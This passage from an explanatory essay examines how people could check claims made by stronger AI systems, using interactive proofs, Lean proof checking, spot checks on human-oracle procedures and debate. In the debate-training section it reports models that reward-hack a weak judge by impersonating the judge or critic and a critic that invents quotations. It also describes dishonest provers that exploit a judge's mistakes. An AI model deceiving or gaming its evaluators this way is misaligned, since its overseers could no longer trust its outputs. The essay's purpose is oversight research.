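But a prover doesn't have to draw its proofs from the same source as the examples used to test the verifier. If a verifier accepts 1% of false proofs, a prover that can test 300 independent attempts in private has a 95% chance of finding one that passes. A prover trained to fool the verifier would probably need far fewer. Soundness has to hold even against the proof most likely to fool the verifier, and a low average error rate on ordinary examples is little evidence that it does.

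### Weaker models as questioners

Developers can also use existing models without training them for the game. In Sedoc, Zhang and Foster's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. A weaker model, the verifier, accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the claim it finds most suspicious. The exchange can last up to 12 turns. The system reports the answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

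On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended its answers under questioning by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The system reported 77% of the answers as reliable, and 84.2% of those were right, about 30 percentage points higher than for the remaining answers. When GPT-5.4-mini questioned OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the system reported only 43% of the answers as reliable, but 97.6% of those were right.

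The method can fail when the questions are too hard for the verifier. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broader set of expert questions, some weak pairings accepted answers that were no more accurate than the ones they rejected, or even less accurate. A verifier can know less than the prover, but it has to know enough to recognise a bad argument. Sedoc and colleagues say that the guarantees of interactive proofs don't carry over to their method. Nearly one in six of the answers that Haiku helped to certify was wrong, whereas the common-divisor verifier never accepts a wrong answer.

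### People as questioners

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by the same three researchers, works out what a guarantee would require when the questioner is a person who makes mistakes. For each check, its theorem requires the largest chance that a false claim passes and the chance that the person carries out the check wrongly. From these, it gives an upper limit on the probability that the person ever accepts a false claim, however clever the prover is.

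One example is checking a matrix product, in which two square grids of numbers, A and B, supposedly multiply to give a third, C. The person picks a random column r of 0s and 1s and compares A × (B × r) with C × r, which avoids repeating the full multiplication. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. For grids with 1,000 rows, each check takes about three million steps, while the usual way of multiplying takes about a billion.

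If the person makes a mistake in 1% of checks, a wrong C passes each check with probability at most 51%, and a right C passes with probability at least 99%.

| Checks | Chance of accepting a wrong product | Chance of accepting a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | at most 3.5% | at least 95% |
| 20 | at most 0.00014% | at least 82% |

Extra checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true one by mistake. Tiredness would make such mistakes more likely, so Zhang and colleagues limit the number of rounds.

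Checking small pieces doesn't always save work. In another example, an organiser checks a conference schedule for conflicts by choosing requirements at random. If one requirement out of 200 is broken, each random check has only a 1 in 200 chance of finding it, so she would do better to go through all 200. The matrix check works because multiplying by a random column makes a single wrong entry show up in half of all possible checks. Arithmetisation does much the same for formulas.

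The theorem assumes values for its two numbers, which the study didn't measure. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with language models in place of people. Whether the accepted answers were more accurate than the others depended on the task and the pair of models. In two further tests, the researchers told the prover to defend a wrong answer, and the verifier rejected most of these attempts. That is encouraging, but the theorem requires a limit that holds for the best possible deception, and a prover simply told to defend a wrong answer may not come close to that.

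### What a proof checker confirms

Mathematics already has fixed verifiers that cover most of the subject. One is Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program at its core, the *kernel*, checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The proof serves as a witness, so the kernel can check it without any record of how it was found. Amit and colleagues count models that write Lean proofs as self-proving models, with Lean as the verifier.

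If the kernel accepts a complete proof, the formal theorem follows from the axioms, unless the kernel or the computer has a fault. Readers still have to check that the proof is complete, because Lean lets an author fill a gap with the word "sorry" and come back to it later. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least ten years, and Quartz (2026) reports that the accompanying Lean code contained no "sorry". Readers should also check the list of axioms, because an author could add the theorem itself as an axiom. The kernel can't check whether the formal theorem states what mathematicians meant.

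Some researchers train models to predict whether Lean will accept a proof, so that they can sort through many candidates on GPUs. These models sometimes accept invalid proofs. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) tries to reduce such errors by requiring two models to agree, or by running one model five times and accepting the proof only if it predicts "valid" at least four times. The predictions are useful for choosing which proofs to pursue, but the chosen proof should still be checked in Lean, because Lean's result doesn't depend on how convincing the proof looks.

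### Problems nobody has solved

Mathematicians can now put Sagan's question to AI models. In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems. Nobody has solved these problems, so nobody can leak the answers, which removes one of the main weaknesses of factoring challenges. A model's failure means little, though, because the problem may be too hard for anyone.

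Testers also have to check that an "open" problem has not already been solved. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the claim relied on a website run by Thomas Bloom, who marks a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The solutions could still be correct, but they were evidence that the model was good at searching, not that it could solve problems mathematicians had been unable to solve.

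A contest called First Proof used ten research problems that their authors had already solved. The authors have something like a trapdoor because they know one solution to each problem, but an AI system may submit a different proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such a proof is hard to verify without expert review.

### The 722 manuscripts

Expert review became much harder to organise on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports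 that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, so these figures don't give a success rate.

About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release of AI mathematical work have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, that leaves about 216 that Lean has not checked. Even if 95% of those are right, about 11 are wrong, and readers can't tell which ones without studying them.

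Errors appeared almost at once, and on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign. It invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the wrong sign, while Infobae credits outside experts. Lean would have rejected a faithful translation of the faulty argument.

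Outside mathematicians have read only a small part of the collection so far. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had been checked in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. An account from late November still mentions only three withdrawals, but this is limited evidence that the other papers are correct, because few people have been able to follow them.

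Many of the AI-written proofs are hard to follow. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing "AI slop" and said that if a stranger had e-mailed it to him, he would probably have deleted it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". She also asked ChatGPT about one of the best-known results, and it called the claim "a serious hallucination". This doesn't show that the result is false, because ChatGPT, like the trained verifiers, can accept a false claim or reject a true one, and no theorem establishes how often it does so.

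### A checked theorem and a different paper

Lean proofs have raised a different problem. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The model's answer was no. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that finding the solution took about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. OpenAI published a paper, along with Lean code that it described as a formalisation of the paper's results.

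In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge shows that the written proof and the Lean code don't match. For instance, Lemma 8.6 of the written proof states a stronger estimate than the one Lean checked. The Lean code therefore doesn't establish that the written proof is correct.

The theorem is probably correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down can rely on the code. But a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in her own work has to check it herself, because the version in the paper differs from the one Lean accepted.

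Lean also can't show whether a model had human help. OpenAI says a single AI agent produced nearly every one of the 722 manuscripts from a single prompt, but it didn't publish the prompts. Sutherland advises treating this claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

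On 26 October, when OpenAI announced its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, it also said that its model had put Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, on a firm mathematical footing. OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof, so outsiders cannot check it. A committee of five physicists will decide what to do with the proof, and Hindustan Times reports that they want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.

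If OpenAI had a complete Lean version, it could in principle convince everyone without revealing the argument. "This formal statement has a Lean proof of at most a million lines" is a claim in NP, and there is a standard way to turn any such claim into a question about colouring a graph with three colours. OpenAI could then use locked boxes to prove that it has a colouring. Without a Lean version, everyone else has to rely on the committee's judgement.

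## What happens to the guarantees when a human judges part of the claim?

Suppose an AI system drafts a contract of 10,000 clauses and claims that a particular lawyer would approve every one. We can easily write down a procedure that settles this by showing her each clause, recording "yes" or "no", and returning "yes" if she never says "no". Every step is precise except the lawyer's judgment, which nobody has a formula for.

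Theorists treat the lawyer as an *oracle*, a source of answers that people can query but not inspect. The rest of the procedure is ordinary computation. A good protocol would let a verifier check the result while asking her far fewer than 10,000 questions, because her time is the expensive part. The model rests on two generous assumptions: her answers count as correct, and the prover can consult her too. In practice, the second assumption means that the AI has to predict her answers.

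### A clause numbered 3, 5

The sum-check protocol ends with the verifier evaluating a polynomial at a random point. If the claim includes the lawyer's judgement, the verifier has to evaluate her judgement at that point too. If a contract has four clauses, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, the lawyer can judge each of them, but the random point might be (3, 5), which doesn't correspond to any clause.

The verifier could try to fill in the missing value. Write a, b, c and d for her answers on the four clauses, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The simplest polynomial that agrees with her on all four is

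a(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + b(1 − x₁)x₂ + cx₁(1 − x₂) + dx₁x₂

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 5, this equals 8a − 10b − 12c + 15d. All four answers affect the result, so the verifier has to ask about every clause before calculating it, which is the work the protocol was supposed to save. With a logical formula, the verifier can skip the table of answers and put 3 and 5 straight into the formula's polynomial.

A result *relativises* if it remains true when every party has access to the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because if the oracle's answers are random, a computer with modest memory can settle some claims by querying it that no single prover can prove to an efficient verifier. Questioning two cooperating provers separately doesn't avoid the problem, because that protocol depends on the same arithmetic.

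The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute has turned this into a rule, which Chen and colleagues quote: an interactive-proof result has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The team calls the rule a heuristic and allows exceptions, so someone may still find a useful method that breaks it. The rule covers cases where something like a person does the checking, so it doesn't rule out self-proving models, whose verifier is a fixed algorithm. A method that follows the rule may still fail, because an oracle represents the limits of human understanding but not the limits of the machines that have to argue with one another.

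### One false answer in 100,000

Chen and colleagues report that Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover method can work for every computation that uses an oracle. The difficulty comes from computations that send the oracle many unrelated questions and whose result depends on every answer.

Suppose a procedure asks a person 100,000 yes-or-no questions and returns "pass" if the number of "yes" answers is even. A single false answer reverses the verdict. If the prover lies about one answer, chosen at random, a verifier that checks 1,000 answers with the person will miss the lie 99% of the time. To have a 99% chance of catching it, the verifier has to ask the person 99,000 of the questions. Questioning the prover can't reduce that number by much, because when the answers are unrelated, 99,999 of them give no information about the last one.

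Sum-check solves a similar problem for formulas by using a polynomial to represent a table, so that a single wrong row changes the polynomial's value at almost every point. The verifier can't do that here without the polynomial for the person's answers.

### Verdicts that survive a few false answers

Few real verdicts depend on whether a count is even. If 60,000 of the 100,000 answers are "yes" and the majority decides the verdict, a prover could falsify 1,000 answers without changing it. Chen and colleagues call a computation *robust* if its result stays the same whenever at most a small fraction of the answers are wrong. They show how a single prover can convince a verifier of the result of a robust computation when the verifier asks the person only a few questions.

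Their simplest version combines Kilian's protocol with spot checks:

1. The prover runs the whole procedure, records every question with its answer, and commits to the record with a hash tree.
2. Using Kilian's protocol, the prover shows that the record fits the procedure. Given these answers, the procedure would ask exactly these questions and return "pass".
3. The verifier picks entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
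4. The verifier puts those questions to the person and rejects the claim if any answer differs from the record.

Suppose the verdict can survive 1% of false answers. A prover with a false claim then has to falsify more than 1% of the record, and the chance that 460 random checks miss every false answer is less than

0.99⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 0.98%

The verifier needs 460 checks whether the procedure asks 100,000 questions or 100 million, because the number depends on how close the verdict is. If the vote had been 50,200 to 49,800, falsifying about 200 answers, or 0.2%, would change the verdict, and the verifier would need about 2,300 checks for the same confidence.

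Spot checks would be useless without step 2. A prover could fill the record with 100,000 copies of a question about a harmless clause and answer every one truthfully. The checks would find only correct answers, even though the questions were the wrong ones. The danger is greater when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the lawyer is first asked whether a clause is unusual, and is asked whether the client can accept the risk only if the first answer is "yes". One false "no" would then remove the second question from the record.

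This version's soundness is computational because it relies on a hash tree, and it fails against an agent that can find hash collisions. Chen and colleagues also give a version with statistical soundness, in which the prover sends a checksum for each layer of questions. The questions in a layer depend only on answers from earlier layers. The checksum is much shorter than the layer, but it determines the record as long as the record is close to the truth. In this version, the number of questions for the person grows with the number of layers, so a procedure with ten layers needs roughly ten times as many.

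#### Oracles with a simple formula

Their other method works for results that aren't robust, if the oracle's answers come from a polynomial of low degree. The prover commits to one polynomial encoding all its questions and another encoding all the answers. The verifier picks a random point and asks for the value of each polynomial there. It then asks the oracle a single question, the value of the first polynomial, and checks that the oracle's answer matches the value of the second.

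One question is enough because two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, which is also why sum-check works. If the procedure asks a million questions and the oracle's polynomial has degree 100, false answers go undetected with probability at most 10⁸/2¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³¹. The commitments also require assuming that certain lattice problems are hard to solve.

This could suit a large database, because a standard technique extends any table of answers to a polynomial. Someone the verifier trusts would have to provide that polynomial's values at the unusual points. For the lawyer, providing them would again require asking her every question first. Chen and colleagues present the method as a first step towards handling oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn to imitate. Such oracles might one day include some kinds of human judgement.

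### Are human judgements robust?

Chen and colleagues think it natural to assume robustness when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and a verdict that changes with a few answers wouldn't mean much. This assumption is reasonable for an opinion survey, but not for the contract. The AI claimed that the lawyer would approve *every* clause, so a single clause that gives away the client's house would make the claim false. If exactly one of the 10,000 clauses does this, 460 random checks miss it 95% of the time.

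Chen and colleagues suggest making a task robust by adding redundancy, for instance by rephrasing each question or asking several people. Simple repetition doesn't help with the contract. If the procedure asks about each clause r times and takes the majority answer, the prover has to falsify about r/2 of the 10,000r answers to hide the bad clause, which is 0.005% of the record whatever the value of r. Catching so small a fraction with 99% confidence takes about 92,000 checks, so it would be easier to have the lawyer read the whole contract. They leave open which realistic tasks are robust and whether redundancy can be developed into a general theory.

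A procedure with many layers may also be fragile, because one false answer can change all the questions after it. If the first question is which country's law applies, a false answer sends the lawyer through the wrong set of questions, and her answers to those could all be true. The definition of robustness takes this into account.

#### Asking several people

Redundancy can still reduce honest mistakes. If each of five people is wrong about a question 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.9% of the time. But people with the same training often make the same mistakes, and so do AI judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates the correlation between errors within juries made up of copies of one AI model. The correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 models on one benchmark, and about 0.7 for the MiniMax models.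 By the kind of formula the study uses, if five judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.95, the jury would still be wrong about 10% of the time. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent.

Human experts may also disagree about the right answer. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fits simple decision rules to the rulings of individual judges in the criminal justice system. Many judges were fairly predictable, but a model fitted to one judge did much worse at predicting another's rulings. It reports that two of the judges disagree in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. If the oracle is an unspecified judge, the verdict may depend on which judge answers.

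Disagreement between human judges can also make an honest prover fail. Suppose the AI predicts one lawyer's answers perfectly, but a second lawyer does the spot checks and agrees with the first only 95% of the time. The AI would pass all 460 checks less than once in ten billion attempts, so the verifier has to allow some mismatches. But then a dishonest prover can hide false answers among them. If it falsifies 1% of the answers, the mismatch rate rises only from 5% to 5.9%. Distinguishing those two rates with a 1% chance of error either way takes about 14,000 checks instead of 460.

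### A second prover

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. One wins exactly when the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Debate works well for the contract. The first AI claims that the lawyer would approve every clause. The second replies that she would reject clause 7,214, and the lawyer then reads that clause.

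Debate can settle every claim in PSPACE, and this result relativises, meaning that it still holds when part of the claim depends on an oracle, such as a human judge. If the claim is that White can force a win at Hex, one AI plays White, another plays Black, and a person looks at the final position. With perfect play, White wins if the claim is true and Black wins if it is false. Because debate uses an opposing AI where the IP = PSPACE protocol uses random numbers, the person sees only an ordinary finished game and never has to answer a question about x₁ = 3, which gives a true-or-false variable a value that means nothing to them. The same method works when the final question is "would you accept this plan?"

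The disadvantage is that perhaps nobody can play perfectly. An honest debater could know that White wins and still lose because it can't find the moves. *Doubly-efficient debate*, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2023, therefore requires honest debaters to succeed with a realistic amount of computing. It applies to claims about a computation that an AI could carry out, with the person as an oracle. One debater does the computation, and the other looks for a mistake in it.

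#### How much the person has to read

The procedure that counts "yes" answers, which defeated every single-prover method, is easy to check this way. Suppose there are five questions, and the person's answers would be yes, no, yes, yes and no. That makes three "yes" answers, an odd number, but Alice claims that the number is even. She has to write down whether the running count is odd or even after each question:

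| Question | Person's answer | True count | Alice's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | odd | odd |
| 2 | no | odd | odd |
| 3 | yes | even | even |
| 4 | yes | odd | odd |
| 5 | no | odd | even |

Alice's list must contain a wrong step, because it starts from zero and ends with the wrong result. Bob points to question 5. The person answers "no", which can't change the count from odd to even, so Alice loses. If Alice had been honest, every step would have followed from the one before, and Bob would have lost whichever step he chose.

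With 100,000 questions, the person still has to answer only one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that for any computation built from simple logical steps, the judge has to read at most

log₂(number of steps) + 3

bits. Here, Bob needs 17 bits to name a step, and the judge reads three more: Alice's count before the step, her count after it, and the person's answer. That makes 20 bits. A computation with a trillion steps would need only 43, although Alice would have to write out all trillion steps and Bob would have to read them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that every claim that debate can settle efficiently has a debate in which the judge reads only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the claim's length.

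#### What debate assumes

With a single prover, soundness holds even if that prover is dishonest, but in debate at least one AI has to be honest and able to find the other's mistakes. Chen and colleagues doubt that this is realistic, since it requires two AIs of equal ability with the right incentives. Irving, Christiano and Amodei themselves noted that debate depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Two copies of one model have equal ability, but they may both miss the same mistakes.

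The person's final answer also has to be right. In the spot-check protocol, the verifier picks questions at random, and a robust verdict can survive a few mistakes by the person. In a debate, an opponent chooses the question. Suppose the lawyer would misjudge 1% of the clauses, or 100 of them. If the contract is sound, a dishonest debater who can predict her mistakes can pick one of those clauses and win every time. The theorems avoid this by assuming that the oracle is always right. Zhang and colleagues point out that in the formal protocols an algorithm does the checking and occasionally consults a person, while in most real conversations with an AI the person has to do the whole check.

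### Mistakes that nobody can find

An honest debater may know that a claim is false but be unable to say where the argument for it goes wrong. Researchers call this the *obfuscated-arguments problem*.

For example, let N be the product of two secret 1024-bit primes, and suppose Alice claims that N is prime. She argues that no number from 2 up to the square root of N divides it, and supports this by splitting the range in half and claiming that neither half contains a factor. Bob has to choose the half where she is wrong, and then she splits that half in the same way.

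Bob knows that Alice's claim is false, because a computer can quickly show that N is not prime without factoring it. But if he could choose the correct half each time, he would find a factor after about a thousand rounds, so he could break RSA. If he guesses, he will almost certainly end up with a small range that contains no factor, and the judge will side with Alice. Alice can win without knowing the factors either, as long as her argument has so many steps that nobody can find the false one.

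In this case, Bob could show the judge the result of the primality test. Other false claims may have no such shortcut, and then the judge has no good rule to follow. If she accepts an argument whenever Bob can't find the mistake, Alice can win with false claims. If she rejects it whenever Bob says there must be a mistake somewhere, he can defeat every true claim the same way.

#### Estimating instead of pointing

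In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied with *prover–estimator debate*. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, now gives each one a probability instead of having to say which is false. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and they continue with that smaller claim.

Suppose Alice splits the range into a million parts that are equally likely to contain the factor. Bob can give each part a one-in-a-million chance. His estimates are then consistent with N having a factor somewhere in the range, even though he hasn't found it. Alice can beat him only by naming a part where his estimate is clearly wrong, and she can't do that unless she knows something about where the factor is. A mistake that is hidden from both of them therefore doesn't help her.

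But a dishonest Bob could say the same thing if N were prime. Each estimate would be wrong by only one in a million, too little for a judge to notice, but together the errors would reverse the conclusion. The guarantee therefore depends on a *stability* assumption, roughly that small errors in the estimates don't change the result much. An honest Alice has to replace the argument from a million parts with a stable one, such as a standard certificate that N is prime. Stability resembles the robustness that Chen and colleagues require, so adding a second prover doesn't completely remove the problem of verdicts that depend on many small details.

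### Debate experiments

Some early experiments gave both debaters information that the judge lacked. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that the debaters could quote from but the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. Weaker AI judges reached 76%, up from 48%. Verified quotations matter a great deal in such a debate because they let the judge check part of an argument directly.

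A superhuman AI's advantage may be better reasoning rather than access to a text that the judge can't see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to this. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about one of these developments, and another copy argued for a false one. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. A total of 507 people took part in five experiments. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

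| What the judges saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| One adviser arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, with weighted voting in a group | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the first and last rows are statistically significant (p = 0.028 for each), and the single adviser didn't help. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carried over to related points, but the p-value for that result is 1.0, so it provides little support for the claim. The final accuracy is also modest for a choice between two answers. The percentages suggest that the first row describes 92 people, of whom 53 ended up with the right answer. Coin flips would give about 46 right answers on average, and 53 or more wouldn't be especially unusual. The debates corrected many false beliefs, but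 a person who relied on one of these judges would still get a wrong answer about two times in five.

AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. When the researchers gave them no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Larger juries of AI judges didn't help significantly. In juries of similar models, a minority with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one, even when the first group had been more confident. In diverse juries, minorities with the wrong answer switched more often. This last result is encouraging because Voudouris and colleagues had suggested diverse juries as a defence against debaters who exploit a judge's regular mistakes.

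#### Training with a critic

Debate can also shape a model's behavior during training. Developers often train a model by having an AI judge score its answers, but the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problems. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to prevent this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which earned points when the judge rejected the solution.

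| Source of the training signal | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between the weaker judge and the correct answers. The best scores with and without a critic differed only slightly, but accuracy fell as training continued without a critic and stayed near its peak with one. This stability matters because people who lack the correct answers can't tell when to stop training. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions from the model without a critic contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. The solver trained in debate with a critic didn't learn to do this.

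However, the critic didn't become an honest debater. Kenton and colleagues told it to confirm correct solutions, but it almost stopped doing so because it earned points only when the judge rejected a solution. Without a word limit, it won nearly every debate by writing long critiques that the judge found convincing. Kenton and colleagues think a critic built on current models will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts it. Limits of up to 150 words solved the problem here, but they could prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

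When the researchers weakened the judge further by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply undid much of the damage. In theory, one honest debater is enough to expose such a lie, but in practice the judge also has to believe that debater. In a separate test, a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

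All of this work was in mathematics, where the researchers could look up the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues expect it to be much harder for an AI judge to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning on subjective questions.

The relative strength of the critic and the judge also matters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate without extra training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That condition should become easier to meet as AI systems improve, since critics can improve along with the systems they criticise. But the paper also cites a comparison of four oversight games, including debate. Debate did best for a fixed gap in strength, though oversight succeeded less often in all four as the gap grew.

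## Why do open-ended claims resist this kind of test?

Spot checks and debate both need somebody who can recognise a right answer. In a factoring challenge, multiplication does that job. Put exactly, a challenge needs a relation R between claims and evidence that meets three conditions:

- The verifier can work out whether R(claim, evidence) holds, with the time and tools it has.
- R(claim, evidence) holds only if the claim is true, apart from a small, known chance of error.
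- If the claim is true, an honest prover can find evidence for which R holds.

The last two conditions are soundness and completeness. The evidence can be a pair of factors, or the record of an exchange in which the verifier generated its own randomness.

A verifier can easily write down a relation for an open-ended claim like "this plan is good for people", such as "nine out of ten economists approve the plan". The verifier can ask the economists, and an honest prover with a good plan can probably persuade them. But economists sometimes approve bad plans, and nobody knows how often they would approve a bad plan written by a superhuman agent.

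Whether the verifier can compute R also depends on what it already knows. Lou Scheffer made this point in reply to Aaronson's post about the NP genie. In 1900 the genie could have described the structure of DNA, but checking the description takes X-ray crystallography, which began in 1912. If Archimedes had asked how to use only a ruler and compass to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, the genie could have said it was impossible because π is transcendental. A modern mathematician would accept that answer, but Archimedes probably couldn't have followed it.

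Claims about the world, about values and about the agent itself fail the conditions in different ways:

| Claim | What the verifier lacks |
|---|---|
| "There is no other life in the galaxy" | A way to look everywhere |
| "There is a 70% chance of rain on 3 May" | The outcome, and even that won't settle it |
| "This drug prevented her stroke" | A view of what would have happened without the drug |
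| "This plan is good for people" | An agreed meaning for "good" |
| "I want to help you" | A view of what the agent will do in situations nobody has tested |

A prover can show that something exists by producing it, but has no equally direct way to show that something doesn't exist. The sum-check protocol can prove that a formula has no solution by working with the formula as a polynomial, but nobody knows how to express a claim about the galaxy that way. A reader called Malcolm noticed that the genie has the same problem, since its "no" comes without a certificate and is useful only to someone who already trusts it. By Scheffer's argument, even an honest "no" might mean that the evidence exists but the questioner wouldn't understand it.

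### Forecasts

We can check a forecast of "rain tomorrow" by waiting a day, but a dry day doesn't refute "a 70% chance of rain", so testers need a long series of such forecasts. They usually check *calibration*, meaning whether it rained on about 70% of the days when the forecaster said 70%. Someone who knows no meteorology can pass this test if it rains on 30% of days and she says 30% every day.

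In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved that a cleverer test doesn't solve this. Suppose a test always ends after a fixed number of days, and anyone who reports the true probabilities has at least a 1 − ε chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Then a randomised forecasting method that uses no knowledge of the weather can have the same chance of passing on every possible sequence of weather.

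Game theory explains this with a game in which an opponent chooses the weather to make the forecaster fail. If she knew the probabilities the opponent was using, she could pass by reporting them. The minimax theorem states, roughly, that in such a game it makes no difference which player has to reveal a randomised strategy first. So she has a single strategy that does just as well without knowing the probabilities, whatever weather the opponent chooses.

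Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, found that this strategy can require enormous computing power. In one of their tests, the outcomes are a string of 0s and 1s that may encode a number followed by its prime factors. A forecaster fails only if this happens and she had given the correct factors a probability below ε. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities fails at most ε of the time, but one who knows nothing about the future has to give the correct factors a probability of at least ε for every number that might come up. We could then sample from her forecasts and expect to see the factors within about 1/ε attempts, so she must in effect be able to factor. To pass another of their tests, which uses the messages of an interactive proof, an ignorant forecaster has to be able to solve every problem in PSPACE.

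These tests keep out weak impostors, but we are worried about a powerful one. An agent that can factor could pass the factoring test while knowing nothing about rain. Every agent passes on a real weather record, because the record doesn't contain factorisations. Chung, Lui and Pass (2013) also prove in *Can theories be tested?* that if an efficient algorithm generates the outcomes, an efficient "charlatan" can pass every efficient test that informed forecasters pass.

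*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the pass mark with a contract that pays according to the outcomes, and checks whether the forecaster accepts it. The contract is meant to attract only forecasters who know something. That makes sense for a consultant, but an agent with other goals might be willing to lose money to seem well informed.

### "This drug is safe"

Suppose an AI system designs a drug for high blood pressure and claims that the drug is safe. Before a verifier can check this claim, people have to make it more precise in several steps, and each step adds something they have to trust.

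| The claim becomes | What people have to trust |
|---|---|
| Adults with high blood pressure can safely take 10 mg a day for a year | That doctors will prescribe it only in this way |
| In that year, it won't cause death, disability or a hospital stay | That this list includes every harm that matters |
| It raises the yearly risk of those harms by less than 1 in 1,000 | The people who chose that limit |
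| In a randomised trial, the difference between the groups was small enough | The random assignment, the doctors' diagnoses and the statistics |
| This program returns "pass" when we run it on the trial's records | The program and the records |

The last claim can be checked with a challenge. Anyone with the records can run the program, and a short cryptographic proof could convince people who aren't allowed to see the records. But the claim is about a file, and no theorem lets us infer from it that the drug is safe.

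The limit of 1 in 1,000 is a value judgement. Someone dying of cancer might accept a drug that seriously harms one patient in ten, but nobody would accept that risk to treat a headache. We can't determine by measurement where the limit should be, and a superhuman agent's opinion about it would be another open-ended claim.

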